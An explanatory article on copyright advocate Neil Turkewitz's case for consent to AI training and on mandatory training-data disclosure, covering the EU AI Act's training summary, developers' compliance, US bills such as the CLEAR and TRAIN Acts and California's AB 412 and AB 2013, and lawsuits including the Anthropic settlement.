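# Neil Turkewitz on mandatory disclosure of AI training data

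## Who is Neil Turkewitz, and why would consent to AI training depend on disclosure?

Neil Turkewitz is a copyright advocate and consultant who campaigns against training artificial intelligence on creative work without the creator's consent. He spent most of his career at the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the trade body of the US record companies. Developers build AI models from text, images, audio, video and code, known as training data. Much of this material is under copyright, and developers have often taken it without asking.

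Many people who object to this practice also want disclosure, which means the developer tells the public, a regulator or a rights holder (the person or company that owns the copyright in a work) what its training data contained. They reason that people cannot grant or refuse permission for a use they do not know about. The EU's AI Act already requires a public account of training data, called the training summary, from providers of "general-purpose AI models", which can perform a wide range of tasks and include large language models. Members of the US Congress have also proposed disclosure laws. Developers object that the make-up of their data is a trade secret, meaning information that has commercial value because it is secret, and which its owner takes reasonable steps to protect.

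### Turkewitz's career and his view of consent

Neil Turkewitz left the RIAA in May 2016 after 29 years there. He was its executive vice president, international. In a tribute, the RIAA (2016) credited him with leading the record industry's work on TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, and on the WIPO Internet Treaties, which extended copyright to digital networks. That November, *Truth on the Market welcomes our newest blogger, Neil Turkewitz* (Manne, 2016) announced his appointment as senior policy counsel at the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank. The center's profile, *Neil Turkewitz*, lists him as a policy advisor on intellectual property. According to the profile, he now runs his own consultancy and belongs to the Artist Rights Alliance.

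His criticism of fair use predates generative AI. Fair use is the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission, judged case by case on four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. In an essay for Fair Use Week, when universities and libraries celebrate the doctrine, Turkewitz attacked the "false premise" that copyright exists to balance the public interest against the interests of private owners. He wrote that people who talk of balance reduce the public interest to getting works as cheaply as possible. He thought the public gains most when creators can earn a living. Long passages of the essay survive in a hostile reply from Techdirt. *Former RIAA Executive Attacks Fair Use* objected that supporters of fair use also care about free expression and access to knowledge, and that people were producing more creative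 work than ever despite widespread infringement.

The disagreement affects how each side judges AI training. Someone who thinks copyright should balance the interests of authors and the public can weigh what a novelist loses when a developer copies her book against what the public gains from the model. On Turkewitz's premises, there is little reason to make that comparison, because the public interest already lies in her being able to sell the work on her own terms.

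He applied this thinking to AI in a review posted on Medium on 29 May 2024. *Responsible AI Starts with Licensing* (Kaufman, 2025) quotes the central passage, in which Turkewitz calls training "a thoroughly consumptive use rather than a secondary one" because a single licence for AI training might exhaust the entire value of a work. A classroom photocopy leaves the market for a book mostly intact, but a model that can supply what the book supplied may not. He therefore rejects every arrangement that weakens the owner's bargaining position in that one sale, including opt-outs, compulsory licences, extended collective licences (under which a collecting society licenses works even for owners who never joined it) and levies. He allows that such tools might suit secondary uses, but not "central economic activities".

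He also makes a legal argument based on treaties he had worked on at the RIAA. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, forbids making copyright depend on formalities, and he counts an opt-out as a formality. Berne also limits exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably harm the author's interests. If licensing for AI becomes a normal way to earn money from a work, an exception for AI training would fail that test.

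Both parts of this argument can be challenged. The EU's text and data mining exception allows copying for automated analysis and, outside scientific research, lets rights holders opt out. Its defenders can reply that the opt-out limits only the exception and places no conditions on the copyright itself. In the United States, the treaty argument is better suited to Congress than to the courts, because the Copyright Act bars owners from claiming rights directly under the Berne Convention, and judges apply the four fair use factors.

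A search found no statement by Turkewitz on mandatory disclosure, whether on the EU's training summary or on the Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act, a 2024 US bill. The closest he comes in the 2024 passage is a demand for "the effective exercise of consent", which does not by itself call for a disclosure law. If every developer asked first, as he wants, owners would learn of each use from the request, and a disclosure law would add little. Disclosure matters to his position because many developers did not ask, and someone must be able to catch those who still don't. The opt-out he rejects depends on disclosure just as much, since an owner who has opted out has no other way to check that the developer complied.

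### From consent to disclosure

Laid out in order, the case for mandatory disclosure runs as follows:

1. Training a model involves copying the works in its training data.
2. Copying a work needs the rights holder's permission unless an exception applies.
3. Rights holders cannot refuse, license or sue over a use they cannot detect.
4. Only the developer knows what it used.
5. The law should therefore make the developer disclose it.

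Turkewitz himself has argued that permission is needed, and he more or less assumes that copying occurs when he describes training as a use of the work. The claims about detection and about what only the developer knows come from his allies.

Kaufman is the more explicit about copying. He is an executive at the Copyright Clearance Center, which sells licences for text, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. He regards the developers' claim that "we do not make copies" as plainly false. A developer first assembles and stores a collection of works, which is a copy in the ordinary sense. Software then breaks the text into tokens (words or fragments of words, each with a number), and training turns these into embeddings, lists of numbers that capture how a word relates to the words around it. Whether the finished model is also a copy is a much harder question. Kaufman thinks it may be,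 because models can sometimes reproduce long passages word for word. Courts have divided on this. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that an image model which stored no works was not an infringing copy, and a week later a Munich court held that song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models were reproductions. The argument for disclosure does not require the model itself to be a copy, because the copies made in assembling the data are enough for copyright law to apply.

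*Transparency in Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, by the Copyright Alliance, an advocacy group for copyright owners, gives the fullest account of why owners need disclosure to detect copying. Its example is the photo agency Getty Images, which sued the image-model developer Stability AI after finding Getty watermarks in the model's output. Few works carry such a mark. A model may have processed a novel once among billions of pages and never repeat a sentence of it, and the developer can add filters that stop the model from repeating anything. The Copyright Alliance concludes that only the developer "truly knows (or should know)" what its data contains, and that it is unreasonable to make owners prove copying by comparing outputs with originals. Disclosure would give owners direct evidence. The words "or should know" matter somewhat because a company that has collected a large part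 of the web may have no list of the works and their owners.

Together, these claims describe a Catch-22 in which an owner needs a lawsuit to obtain proof of copying and needs that proof to bring a lawsuit. This overstates what US procedure requires, because a complaint in federal court needs only facts that make the claim plausible, not proof. If the complaint survives a motion to dismiss, the case moves to discovery, where each side can demand the other's documents and data. The real obstacle is finding a first lead, because an owner with no hint that a developer used her work has nothing plausible to plead, and no lawyer will take the case on a guess.

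Apart from enforcement, Kaufman wants disclosure because a pharmaceutical company that uses AI in research decisions, for example, needs to know whether the model learned from final published papers or from junk science. This reason would hold even if developers owed creators nothing. The copyright argument would fail in that case, so it depends heavily on whether training is fair use.

### If training is fair use

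Where fair use applies, the developer needs no permission, so an owner who learns that her work was in the training data cannot act on that knowledge. In *Knowing Is (Only) Half the Battle*, the law firm AGG makes this objection to the TRAIN Act, a bill that would let creators subpoena training records. The firm writes that disclosure may establish that a developer ingested a work, but "ingestion is not yet synonymous with infringement". Buick (2025) similarly concludes in *Copyright and AI training data* that transparency rules alone will not resolve the conflict over training.

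US authorities have not agreed on whether training AI on copyrighted works is fair use. The Copyright Office, which advises Congress, concluded in a May 2025 draft report on generative AI training that some training would be fair use and some would not. It said that commercial use of huge numbers of works to produce material that competes with them goes beyond the established limits of fair use, especially where the developer obtained the works illegally. The Office also accepted a theory of market dilution, under which a flood of AI-generated romance novels can harm the market for a human author's romance novel even if none of them copies it. Techdirt's *The U.S. Copyright Office’s Draft Report On AI Training* called the report rushed and wrong on the central legal issue.

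Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within days of each other the following month. In a suit by three authors against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was "exceedingly transformative" and a fair use. He compared the authors' fear of competition to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many rival books. He also approved Anthropic's practice of buying printed books, cutting off the bindings and scanning the pages. But he refused to excuse the company for downloading millions of pirated books to build a permanent library.

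Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, almost reluctantly, in a suit by thirteen authors against Meta. He thought the comparison with schoolchildren was a poor one, because a person who learns to write cannot produce endless competing works in moments. He thought market dilution might well defeat fair use in many cases, but Meta won because these authors had offered no meaningful evidence of it. His decision applied only to those thirteen authors.

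The judges did agree that lost licence fees for AI training do not count as market harm, which hurts Turkewitz's position. They reasoned that an owner can lose such fees only if the law already entitles her to them, and that entitlement is what is in dispute. The Copyright Office would count the fees where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop. Kaufman quotes the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg making much the same argument, pointing to the licences that news publishers have already sold. Turkewitz's claim that a training licence might exhaust a work's value depends on counting these fees. If they are excluded, so is the central part of his economic case, and an owner has to prove some other damage, such as lost sales.

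In 2026 the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI, maker of ChatGPT, in the litigation that includes the New York Times's suit, as Walled Culture's *US government argues that fair use applies to OpenAI’s training of LLMs* reported in September. Masnick (2026), in *The DOJ’s AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct*, distrusted the department's motives but agreed with its legal argument. He warned that a ruling against OpenAI would endanger search engines, book scanning and research by text and data mining, all of which depend on copying whole works. Kaufman's article contains a possible answer, which is that a language model can sometimes rebuild a document, while a search index cannot do so from its entries. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, one of the groups Turkewitz had named in his Fair Use Week essay, argued in Noble and McSherry's *EFF to Courts* (2026) that using copyright to protect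 existing gatekeepers and the profits of large rights holders helps neither the public nor individual artists.

A government brief does not bind the court, and the dispute was still going on when the Copyright Alliance (2026) announced its own brief in the same litigation on 29 October 2026. The announcement's headline referred to the "stealing" of creative works.

Whether AI training requires permission is unsettled in the United States, but there is reason to require disclosure before the courts decide, because fair use depends on facts about the particular use and the developer holds most of them. In the Anthropic case, the decisive fact was where the books came from. On Judge Alsup's reasoning, an owner had a claim if the copy of her book was pirated, but not if it was lawfully bought and scanned. She could not have told which it was from knowing only that her title was in the training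 data. If appeal courts adopt his view, the most valuable disclosure for US owners will be the sources of the copies, well ahead of lists of titles. Market dilution arguments need evidence about what the model produces and what readers buy, which no inventory of training data supplies.

### How the authors suing Anthropic found their books

Copyright owners have also sued without a disclosure law. Walled Culture put the number of lawsuits at nearly 200 by September 2026. If secrecy prevented enforcement, there should be far fewer lawsuits.

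The suit against Anthropic shows how people get around the secrecy. In 2020 EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, released a large collection of text called the Pile, with a paper describing its contents. The Pile included Books3, about 197,000 books taken from a pirate site. In September 2023 *The Atlantic* published a tool that let writers search Books3 for their names and see which of their books it contained. In July 2024 an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed to reporters that the company had used the Pile in training Claude. With that confirmation and a way to find their books in the dataset, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson had enough for a complaint, and they sued the next month.

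Discovery then revealed that Anthropic had downloaded at least five million copies of books from Library Genesis, a pirate library, in 2021, and at least two million more from another, the Pirate Library Mirror, in 2022. The authors had not known this when they filed. In July 2025 Judge Alsup allowed them to represent other owners whose books came from those two libraries. He left out Books3, the dataset that had made the suit possible, because its records were too poor to identify the works reliably.

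Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion in a settlement covering about 482,000 works, or roughly $3,100 each before lawyers' fees. The company had reason to settle, since US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, which could have exceeded $70 billion in total.

The authors escaped the Catch-22 without a disclosure law, but they still relied on disclosures by a volunteer group, a magazine and a company spokesperson, none of whom had a duty to provide them. Similarly, one of the visual artists who sued Stability AI in 2023 kept her claim alive partly by searching for her name in an index of the public dataset behind the model. The authors who sued Meta relied on the company's own February 2023 paper on its first Llama model, which named Books3 as a source. They had sued by July, and that same month Meta described the data for Llama 2 only as a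 new mix of publicly available material. Whatever the reason for the change, a developer that is sued over what it disclosed has an obvious motive to disclose less next time. OpenAI had already declined to describe the dataset behind GPT-4. Developers are likely to volunteer less evidence as the lawsuits multiply, and a legal duty would make a difference more for this reason than because of the logic of the Catch-22 alone.

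Copyright owners with less money are at a disadvantage at every stage. Of some seven million downloaded copies, only about 7% correspond to a work on the settlement list. Many of the rest were duplicates, but others were excluded because the class covered only books with a standard commercial identifier and a timely US copyright registration. Publishers routinely obtain both, but self-published novelists often don't. Most photographs and independent recordings have nothing like the catalogue numbers that were used to match files to owners. Without timely registration, an owner also can't claim fixed statutory damages and must prove actual losses, which for a single work will rarely cover a lawyer's fees.

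Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2025), in *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering*, describe current regulation as mostly reactive. The writers who sued Anthropic, for example, did so more than three years after the first downloads, when the company had long since trained and sold its models. They obtained money but never had the chance to refuse, which is what Turkewitz means by consent. Under a law requiring disclosure only when a model is released, they would have learned of the copying sooner and without having to investigate, but still after it had happened.

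Knowing that a work was used also doesn't give its creator the means to act. In written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Jeffrey Harleston, general counsel of Universal Music Group, favoured labelling AI-generated content but added that where a developer had trained on unauthorised work, telling people so "does not solve the underlying problem" (Harleston, 2023). He wanted copyright law enforced as well. Universal can pay for that enforcement itself, but an illustrator who finds her portfolio in a developer's disclosure would still need a copyright registration, a lawyer willing to wait for payment and, most likely, several thousand other illustrators with the same claim.

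## What does the EU's training summary tell a copyright owner?

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act gives developers of general-purpose AI models two copyright duties. Under Article 53(1)(c), a developer must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting opt-outs from the text and data mining exception. Article 53(1)(d) requires the training summary, which must be "sufficiently detailed" and follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Open-source developers also have both duties.

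A copyright owner who has opted out needs both the developer's copyright policy and its training summary. The policy describes how the developer will notice her opt-out, and the summary should help her check that the developer did. The AI Office (2025) described the summary as "closely interlinked" with the copyright policy when it presented its first draft of the summary form.

### The Commission's template

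The European Commission published the final form on 24 July 2025 in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form has three parts.

In the first part, which covers general information, the developer identifies itself and the model, and gives the date of the model's release in the EU, the latest date of data collection and the main languages. It also ticks one of three very wide size bands for each type of content. For images, the bands are under a million, a million to a billion, and over a billion. The developer does not have to reveal how much content came from each source.

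The second part lists the sources themselves, and the level of detail varies, partly to protect trade secrets.

| Source of the data | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Free public datasets | Name and link for each large one (over 3% of the public data of that type); a general description of the rest |
| Datasets licensed from rights holders | Whether there are any, and the type of content |
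| Other private datasets | Names, if already public; otherwise a general description |
| Web crawling | Names and behaviour of the crawlers, dates, kinds of site, and a list of the main domain names |
| Users' data | Whether the developer used any, and from which of its products |
| AI-generated data | Which models produced it |
| Anything else, including scanned material | A description in words |

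A developer that bought and scanned millions of books, as Anthropic did, could therefore report them in a sentence or two without naming any titles.

The developer must list the top 10% of the domain names it crawled (in the form "example.com"), ranked by the amount of content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is lower. A large developer that crawled 100,000 sites would have to name 10,000 of them, and a small one would have to name 1,000. The rule applies only to crawling by the developer or on its behalf. Pages from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, count as a public dataset, and the developer need only name the archive.

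It is unclear how developers should do the ranking. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* noted that size could mean file size, the number of tokens or something else. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported uncertainty over whether to rank each type of content separately or all types together. This matters to photographers because pictures take up far more storage than text, so a portfolio site might make the list if sites are ranked by file size but fall far short if they are ranked by word count.

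In the third part, the developer describes how it respected opt-outs before and during collection and what it did to remove illegal content. It also states whether it has signed the Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments for complying with the Act.

### Deadlines and fines

Since 2 August 2025, any developer releasing a model in the EU has had to publish the summary by the day of release. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older models, and may leave gaps if they explain why they cannot recover the information. If a developer trains a model further on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

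The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The EU amended the AI Act that year through the Digital Omnibus, which pushed back some deadlines, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026). The dates for general-purpose models seem unchanged, since WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) still listed the original ones that August.

A developer that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market. But the AI Office checks only whether the developer has filled in the form properly, not whether a particular work was in the training data.

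### A photographer reads OpenAI's summary

Suppose a photographer shows her work on her own small website. In 2024 she edited its robots.txt file, which tells crawlers what they may collect, to keep out OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot. She now reads OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra*, dated 2 September 2026, the day before the model's EU release.

A copyright owner learns that OpenAI trained the model on more than a billion images, some of them from public sources, and that its crawling collected images as well as text. OpenAI says it designed GPTBot to obey robots.txt and not to bypass paywalls. If her hosting company keeps records of visits to her site, she can search them for GPTBot and compare the visitor's IP address with those OpenAI publishes. A visit to her pictures after she opted out would be useful evidence, but not proof that OpenAI trained on them, because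 the company filters what it collects.

The dates are less reassuring, because she could not have blocked GPTBot for most of the collection period, which OpenAI gives as roughly March 2013 to May 2026. The company was founded only in December 2015 and first published GPTBot's name in August 2023. OpenAI does not say whether it discards pictures it already holds when a site later opts out.

A copyright owner cannot find out from OpenAI's summary whether the company crawled her site. In the space for domain names, OpenAI gives only kinds of site, such as "community and general-interest sites" and "region-specific portals". The form plainly calls for names, although the Commission's notice loosely describes the list as a summary in "narrative form", which gives developers some basis for arguing otherwise.

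Even a proper list might not have helped her. A small site could easily fall outside the top 10%, so its absence wouldn't prove that it hadn't been scraped. A list of domains also wouldn't show whether copies of her photographs had been scraped from a magazine's website or a social network, where her robots.txt file has no effect.

The rest of the form offers her little more. The only public dataset OpenAI names is Common Crawl, and OpenAI mentions only text from it. It does not name the image datasets. For licensed content, OpenAI added an "Other" box instead of ticking "yes" or "no", and described broad partnerships without identifying the partners. The European Commission asks for little information about licensed content because the rights holders concerned are parties to the licences, but a photographer whose picture agency signs on her behalf may know nothing about the licence.

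She would learn even less from Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family. Google names no public datasets and describes the sites it crawled only as educational, government, legal and research. European Commission officials say in the *General FAQ* that owners will be better able to judge how far a developer met the conditions for lawful text and data mining. But this photographer has only OpenAI's word on whether it respected her opt-out, which is the point that matters most to her.

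Her easiest next step is to write to OpenAI. The Commission recommends that developers tell owners, on request, whether they used content from a particular domain, but developers can refuse. She could also complain to the AI Office, which has opened a complaint tool, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office could require OpenAI to add the missing domain names, but it would not look for her photographs.

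After that she would need to go to court. In its notice, the Commission refers owners to Article 8 of the EU directive on enforcing intellectual property rights, under which a judge can order a company to reveal where infringing goods or services came from. A judge can do this only in infringement proceedings and on a justified request, so she would have to start a case first. Without a record of GPTBot's visits, she would have very little evidence to support it.

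### How many developers have complied

Few developers published a summary in the first year. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. Open Future, a digital policy think tank, suggested in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that the companies were delaying, each waiting for another to publish the first full summary while the AI Office still had no power to act. The dates fit this explanation. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in the EU in November 2025 but dated its summary 2 July 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content* for GPT-5.2 is dated 30 July, three days before enforcement began.

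Two of the three researchers work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which has kept count of the public summaries since. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported a total of 39. By early December, its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 from 28 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

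The lab also lists 46 models that it believes need a summary but for which it could not find one. Four are from IBM, which has no summaries on the lab's list. The figure is open to argument. For example, the lab counts Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as missing a summary, but Google treats it as part of the Gemini 3 Pro family and covers it in that family's summary. The Commission allows several models to share a summary if the contents would be identical.

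A published summary may not comply with the template. The lab grades summaries for transparency and usefulness against 242 criteria. The summary for GPT-6 Astra received a C+ and a D+, and those for Anthropic's models did about as well or slightly worse. Pleias, a French start-up, got an A+ for both on its latest models, which shows that developers can fill in the template well. But Pleias trains on public domain and openly licensed material, so it has much less to fear from naming its sources.

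In August the AI Accountability Lab reported that no developer had named the websites it crawled. Most developers that used Common Crawl also did not say which edition they used, so copyright owners could not check whether it contained their pages.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. They went to more than 30 developers, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed to Euractiv that the questions covered copyright as well as security (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In early December the lab said the Office was still investigating the summaries. Owners will learn much more if the Office decides that a list of categories does not count as a list of domain names.

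### Ingredients and recipe

People were arguing over how much detail is "sufficient" before the template existed. In December 2024 a task force reported to the French council that advises the culture minister on copyright, aiming to shape France's position in the EU negotiations. In *Report Task Force on the implementation of the European regulation*, Bensamoun, Ferreira and Pascal (2024) argued that the Act does not rule out a list of the protected works used in training. They compared the content to ingredients and the developer's methods of filtering and processing it to a recipe. On their reading, the word "summary" allows a developer to keep those methods secret, but not the content.

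Bensamoun and colleagues wanted developers to publish the address of each page they had collected and the date they collected it. They also wanted the main points of the opt-out policy in the same document, because they considered the duties in (c) and (d) inseparable. The photographer could then search for her own pages and compare the dates with the day she opted out. Bensamoun and colleagues accepted that the list would include some material the developer later filtered out, but they thought the developer could then prove it had not used that material.

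The Commission replied in its notice that details of individual works would go beyond a "summary". Both sides rely on Recital 107, a passage in the Act's preamble, which calls for a summary "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". The recital's examples are a list of the main data collections and a description in words of the other sources. These favour the Commission, because they would be strange examples of a duty to list billions of web pages. But the summary's stated purpose is to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, and on that point the French have the better argument. A list that leaves out nine sites in ten is hard to call comprehensive, even if the remaining tenth supplied most of the data. A national newspaper would probably find its name on an honest list, so the cut-off suits it much better than it suits a photographer.

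Rita Matulionyte doubts that any one form of disclosure will work for all training data. In *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency*, an article in the University of New Hampshire's law review *IDEA* (2026), she concludes that publishing whole datasets, publishing summaries and certifying datasets may each suit some datasets but fail for others once cost, privacy, trade secrets and effectiveness are considered. The OpenAI summary partly supports her view. A copyright owner who knows which edition of Common Crawl was used can look up their site in its public index, but has no way to check whether their work is in an unnamed collection of images.

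Matulionyte proposes a framework based on flexibility, accountability and a holistic approach to copyright law, which countries could adapt to their own rules. She argues that it would be more effective than the existing measures and would protect trade secrets and privacy. But flexibility may make it harder for copyright owners to compare developers, which is easy only if all developers answer the same questions.

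### The EU's copyright review

The rules may change again. In a resolution adopted on 10 March 2026, the European Parliament called existing EU law insufficient for generative AI and asked for more transparency and fair payment. The European Commission replied in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) that it was preparing a review of the 2019 copyright directive, including the text and data mining exception, and would explore "complementary mechanisms" to give owners the information they need for licensing and enforcement. It did not commit to any particular change.

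When they replied, the Court of Justice had not yet interpreted the exception in a Hungarian news publisher's case against Google. If the Court held that the exception does not cover training generative models, developers could no longer rely on an owner's failure to opt out. Owners would then read the summaries mainly for evidence that developers had used their work.

The Commission was also finishing a study of a central registry for opt-outs. The registry would use digital fingerprints, which identify a work from its content, so a photographer's opt-out could apply to copies of her pictures on other people's websites. Turkewitz objects that opt-outs breach the Berne Convention, and his objection would apply even more strongly to a registry that owners had to join. The Commission seems to recognize this problem, because it says any such system must not circumvent the EU's obligations under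 Berne.

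## What would US bills and laws make developers disclose?

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's training summary. California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a general description of their training data. Federal and California legislators have proposed stronger measures, but none had become law by late 2026.

Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the *Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act of 2024* in the US House of Representatives in April 2024. It never left the House Judiciary Committee, and LegiScan's *Comments* page lists it as dead. On 10 February 2026, Schiff, now a senator, and Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, introduced a successor, the *Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting Act* (2026), or CLEAR Act. Senator Schiff's office (2026) reported endorsements from more than 25 groups, including the RIAA,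 Turkewitz's former employer. At the end of August, PRIA's policy tracker page, *CLEAR Act*, showed no progress beyond the bill's introduction.

The TRAIN Act would let copyright owners subpoena training records. In July 2025, Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, introduced the Senate version, the *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (2025), with Schiff among his co-sponsors. A House version with the same terms followed on 22 January 2026, according to Mondaq's *New House Bill on AI Transparency Aims to Pull Back the Curtain*. It was still in committee when AGG wrote about it in mid-2026. The CLEAR and TRAIN Acts will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027.

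California's AB 412, the California Legislature's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2026), got further. It would have let the owner of a work ask a developer directly whether it had used that work. The state Assembly voted 45–16 for the bill in May 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee voted 12–0 for it in June 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*. But the Senate Appropriations Committee held it back on 13 August, according to the committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2026). The *Legislative Update* from CSAC, the association of California's counties, called the bills held that week "effectively dead", because the session was about to end.

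| Measure | Who must disclose | What, and to whom | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff's 2024 bill | Whoever creates or significantly alters a dataset | A summary of the copyrighted works used, to the Copyright Office for a public database | 30 days before release; for existing systems, within 30 days of the law taking effect | At least $5,000 |
| CLEAR Act | Whoever uses a dataset to train or release a model | A summary of each registered work, to the same kind of database | 30 days before commercial use or release; for existing models, within 30 days of the Office issuing its rules | At least $5,000 per missing notice, up to $2.5 million a year; an injunction and the owner's legal fees |
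| TRAIN Act | The developer | Copies or records of one owner's works, to that owner | "Expeditiously", after a subpoena | A presumption of copying, and the usual sanctions for defying a subpoena |
| AB 412 | The developer of a model in commercial use in California | A list of one owner's registered works, to that owner | Within 30 days of a request | $1,000 a day or actual damages, after a 30-day chance to comply |
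| AB 2013 (in force) | The developer of a system offered to Californians | A "high-level summary" of datasets, on its own website | Before each release or substantial modification | None specified |

### Public notice or private answer

Schiff's two bills would let anyone search the Copyright Office's database, including journalists, writers' unions and owners who had never heard of a developer. Under the TRAIN Act and AB 412, only owners who ask get an answer, and they won't think to ask unless they already suspect that their work was used.

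The TRAIN Act is modeled on a subpoena process used against online piracy, according to *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks TRAIN Act of 2025* (2025), from Senator Welch's office. In a piracy case, a copyright owner who has found an illegal copy can have a court clerk order an internet company to identify the alleged infringer. With AI training, the owner knows who the developer is but needs evidence that it copied her work. The bill therefore requires her only to swear that she has a "subjective good faith belief" that the developer used her work, and the clerk must issue the subpoena if the papers are in order. No judge examines her reasons first, although a court can punish a request made in bad faith.

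The two designs also divide the labor differently between developers and owners. To write a full notice, a developer has to identify every copyrighted work in its data, including millions whose owners will never check the notice. An owner who makes a request tells the developer what to search for. That takes much less effort per model if few owners ask, but owners who don't suspect their work was used won't find out. Schiff's support for both kinds of bill makes sense, because a public notice could give an owner the suspicion she needs to seek a subpoena.

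### A novelist with two books

Suppose a novelist's publisher registered her first book with the Copyright Office, but she published her second herself and did not register it. A developer downloaded both from a pirate library and trained a model on them.

If a developer keeps a training dataset private, a copyright owner currently has to sue to find out whether her work is in it. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee say this of training data in general in their analysis of AB 412, *Generative artificial intelligence* (2026). That is a little too strong, since writers found their books in Books3 with *The Atlantic*'s search tool.

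Schiff's 2024 bill would have covered both novels, because copyright exists without registration, but she might not have found their titles in the database. The bill called for a "sufficiently detailed summary". The EU's AI Act also uses the words "sufficiently detailed", and the European Commission decided that they did not require a list of works. The Copyright Office would have had to settle the point in regulations. It would have had six months to issue them, but developers of existing systems would have had to file within 30 days, possibly before any rules existed. Whoever made the dataset would have had to file. For the Pile, that was the volunteers at EleutherAI, and Anthropic would have had to file only if it had altered the collection significantly.

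The CLEAR Act fixes several of these problems. The duty falls on whoever uses the data, developers of existing models can wait for the rules, and the notice must summarise "each" copyrighted work, which makes a vague description harder to defend. But the Act covers only registered works and certain old sound recordings, so the novelist would find her first book in a notice but not her second. The limit is practical because developers can check their data against a register, and nobody has a list of unregistered works. The California legislature's background paper *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2025) explains that an owner also has to register before she can sue for infringement. She can register after discovering the copying, but the novelist would never discover that her second book had been copied.

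She could sue the developer under the CLEAR Act if it filed no notice. Any penalty would go to the Copyright Office and be capped at $2.5 million a year, far less than the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay over pirated books. A developer with similar copies to hide might well choose the penalty. The injunction is a more serious threat, because a judge could order the developer to stop using her novel until it files. Staff wrote in the California paper that there seems to be no practical way to remove a single work from a trained model, so the developer might have to withdraw the model or file the notice.

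The TRAIN Act covers both books, but she would need a reason to suspect that a developer had used them. Finding her novels in a pirate library that AI developers are known to have used would probably be enough. She would then need a separate subpoena for each developer, and 28 of them have published training summaries in the EU alone. She could not share the records without authorisation, even with a writers' group looking for other victims of the same download.

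AGG calls the TRAIN Act's teeth "quite dull" because a developer that ignores a subpoena faces only a presumption that it copied the work. That presumption does little against a developer that admits copying and relies on fair use, as Meta did. But AGG overlooks that the ordinary rules on subpoenas would also apply, and they allow a judge to hold a company in contempt.

AB 412 would have been the easiest for her to use. She would fill in a form on the developer's website, prove her identity and give her first book's registration number, without needing a court or a lawyer. The developer would have to search all the relevant datasets using methods that can find excerpts and reformatted copies. The TRAIN Act has no rules on how to search, so a developer whose files had lost their titles could more easily report that it found nothing. AB 412 was weaker on deadlines. A developer could safely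 ignore each request past the 30-day deadline until the requester threatened to sue, because it would then get another 30 days to answer and owe nothing if it did.

In *California's AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible*, Mullin (2026) argued for the Electronic Frontier Foundation that developers could not comply with the bill. AB 412 also had a legal weakness that the federal bills avoid, because federal law prevents states from creating rights equivalent to copyright. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff thought the bill would probably survive that rule, since it neither prohibited training nor required payment. They were unsure whether a court would still find that it obstructed federal copyright law, which allows subpoenas before a lawsuit only in certain situations.

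Under AB 2013, the only one of these measures in force, the novelist can learn that a model's training data includes copyrighted material, but not whether any of it is hers.

### What AB 2013 has produced

Jacqui Irwin, the Assembly member behind AB 2013, wanted to help consumers compare AI systems and judge whether to trust them, according to Perkins Coie's *AB 2013 New California AI Law Mandates Disclosure GenAI Training Data*. The law, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, lists twelve items that developers must disclose, including the sources or owners of the training datasets, the approximate size of the datasets, and when the data was collected. Developers must also disclose whether the datasets contain copyrighted material or personal information, and whether they bought or licensed the datasets. Systems built solely for security or for flying aircraft are exempt, as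 are those made for national defence and available only to the federal government.

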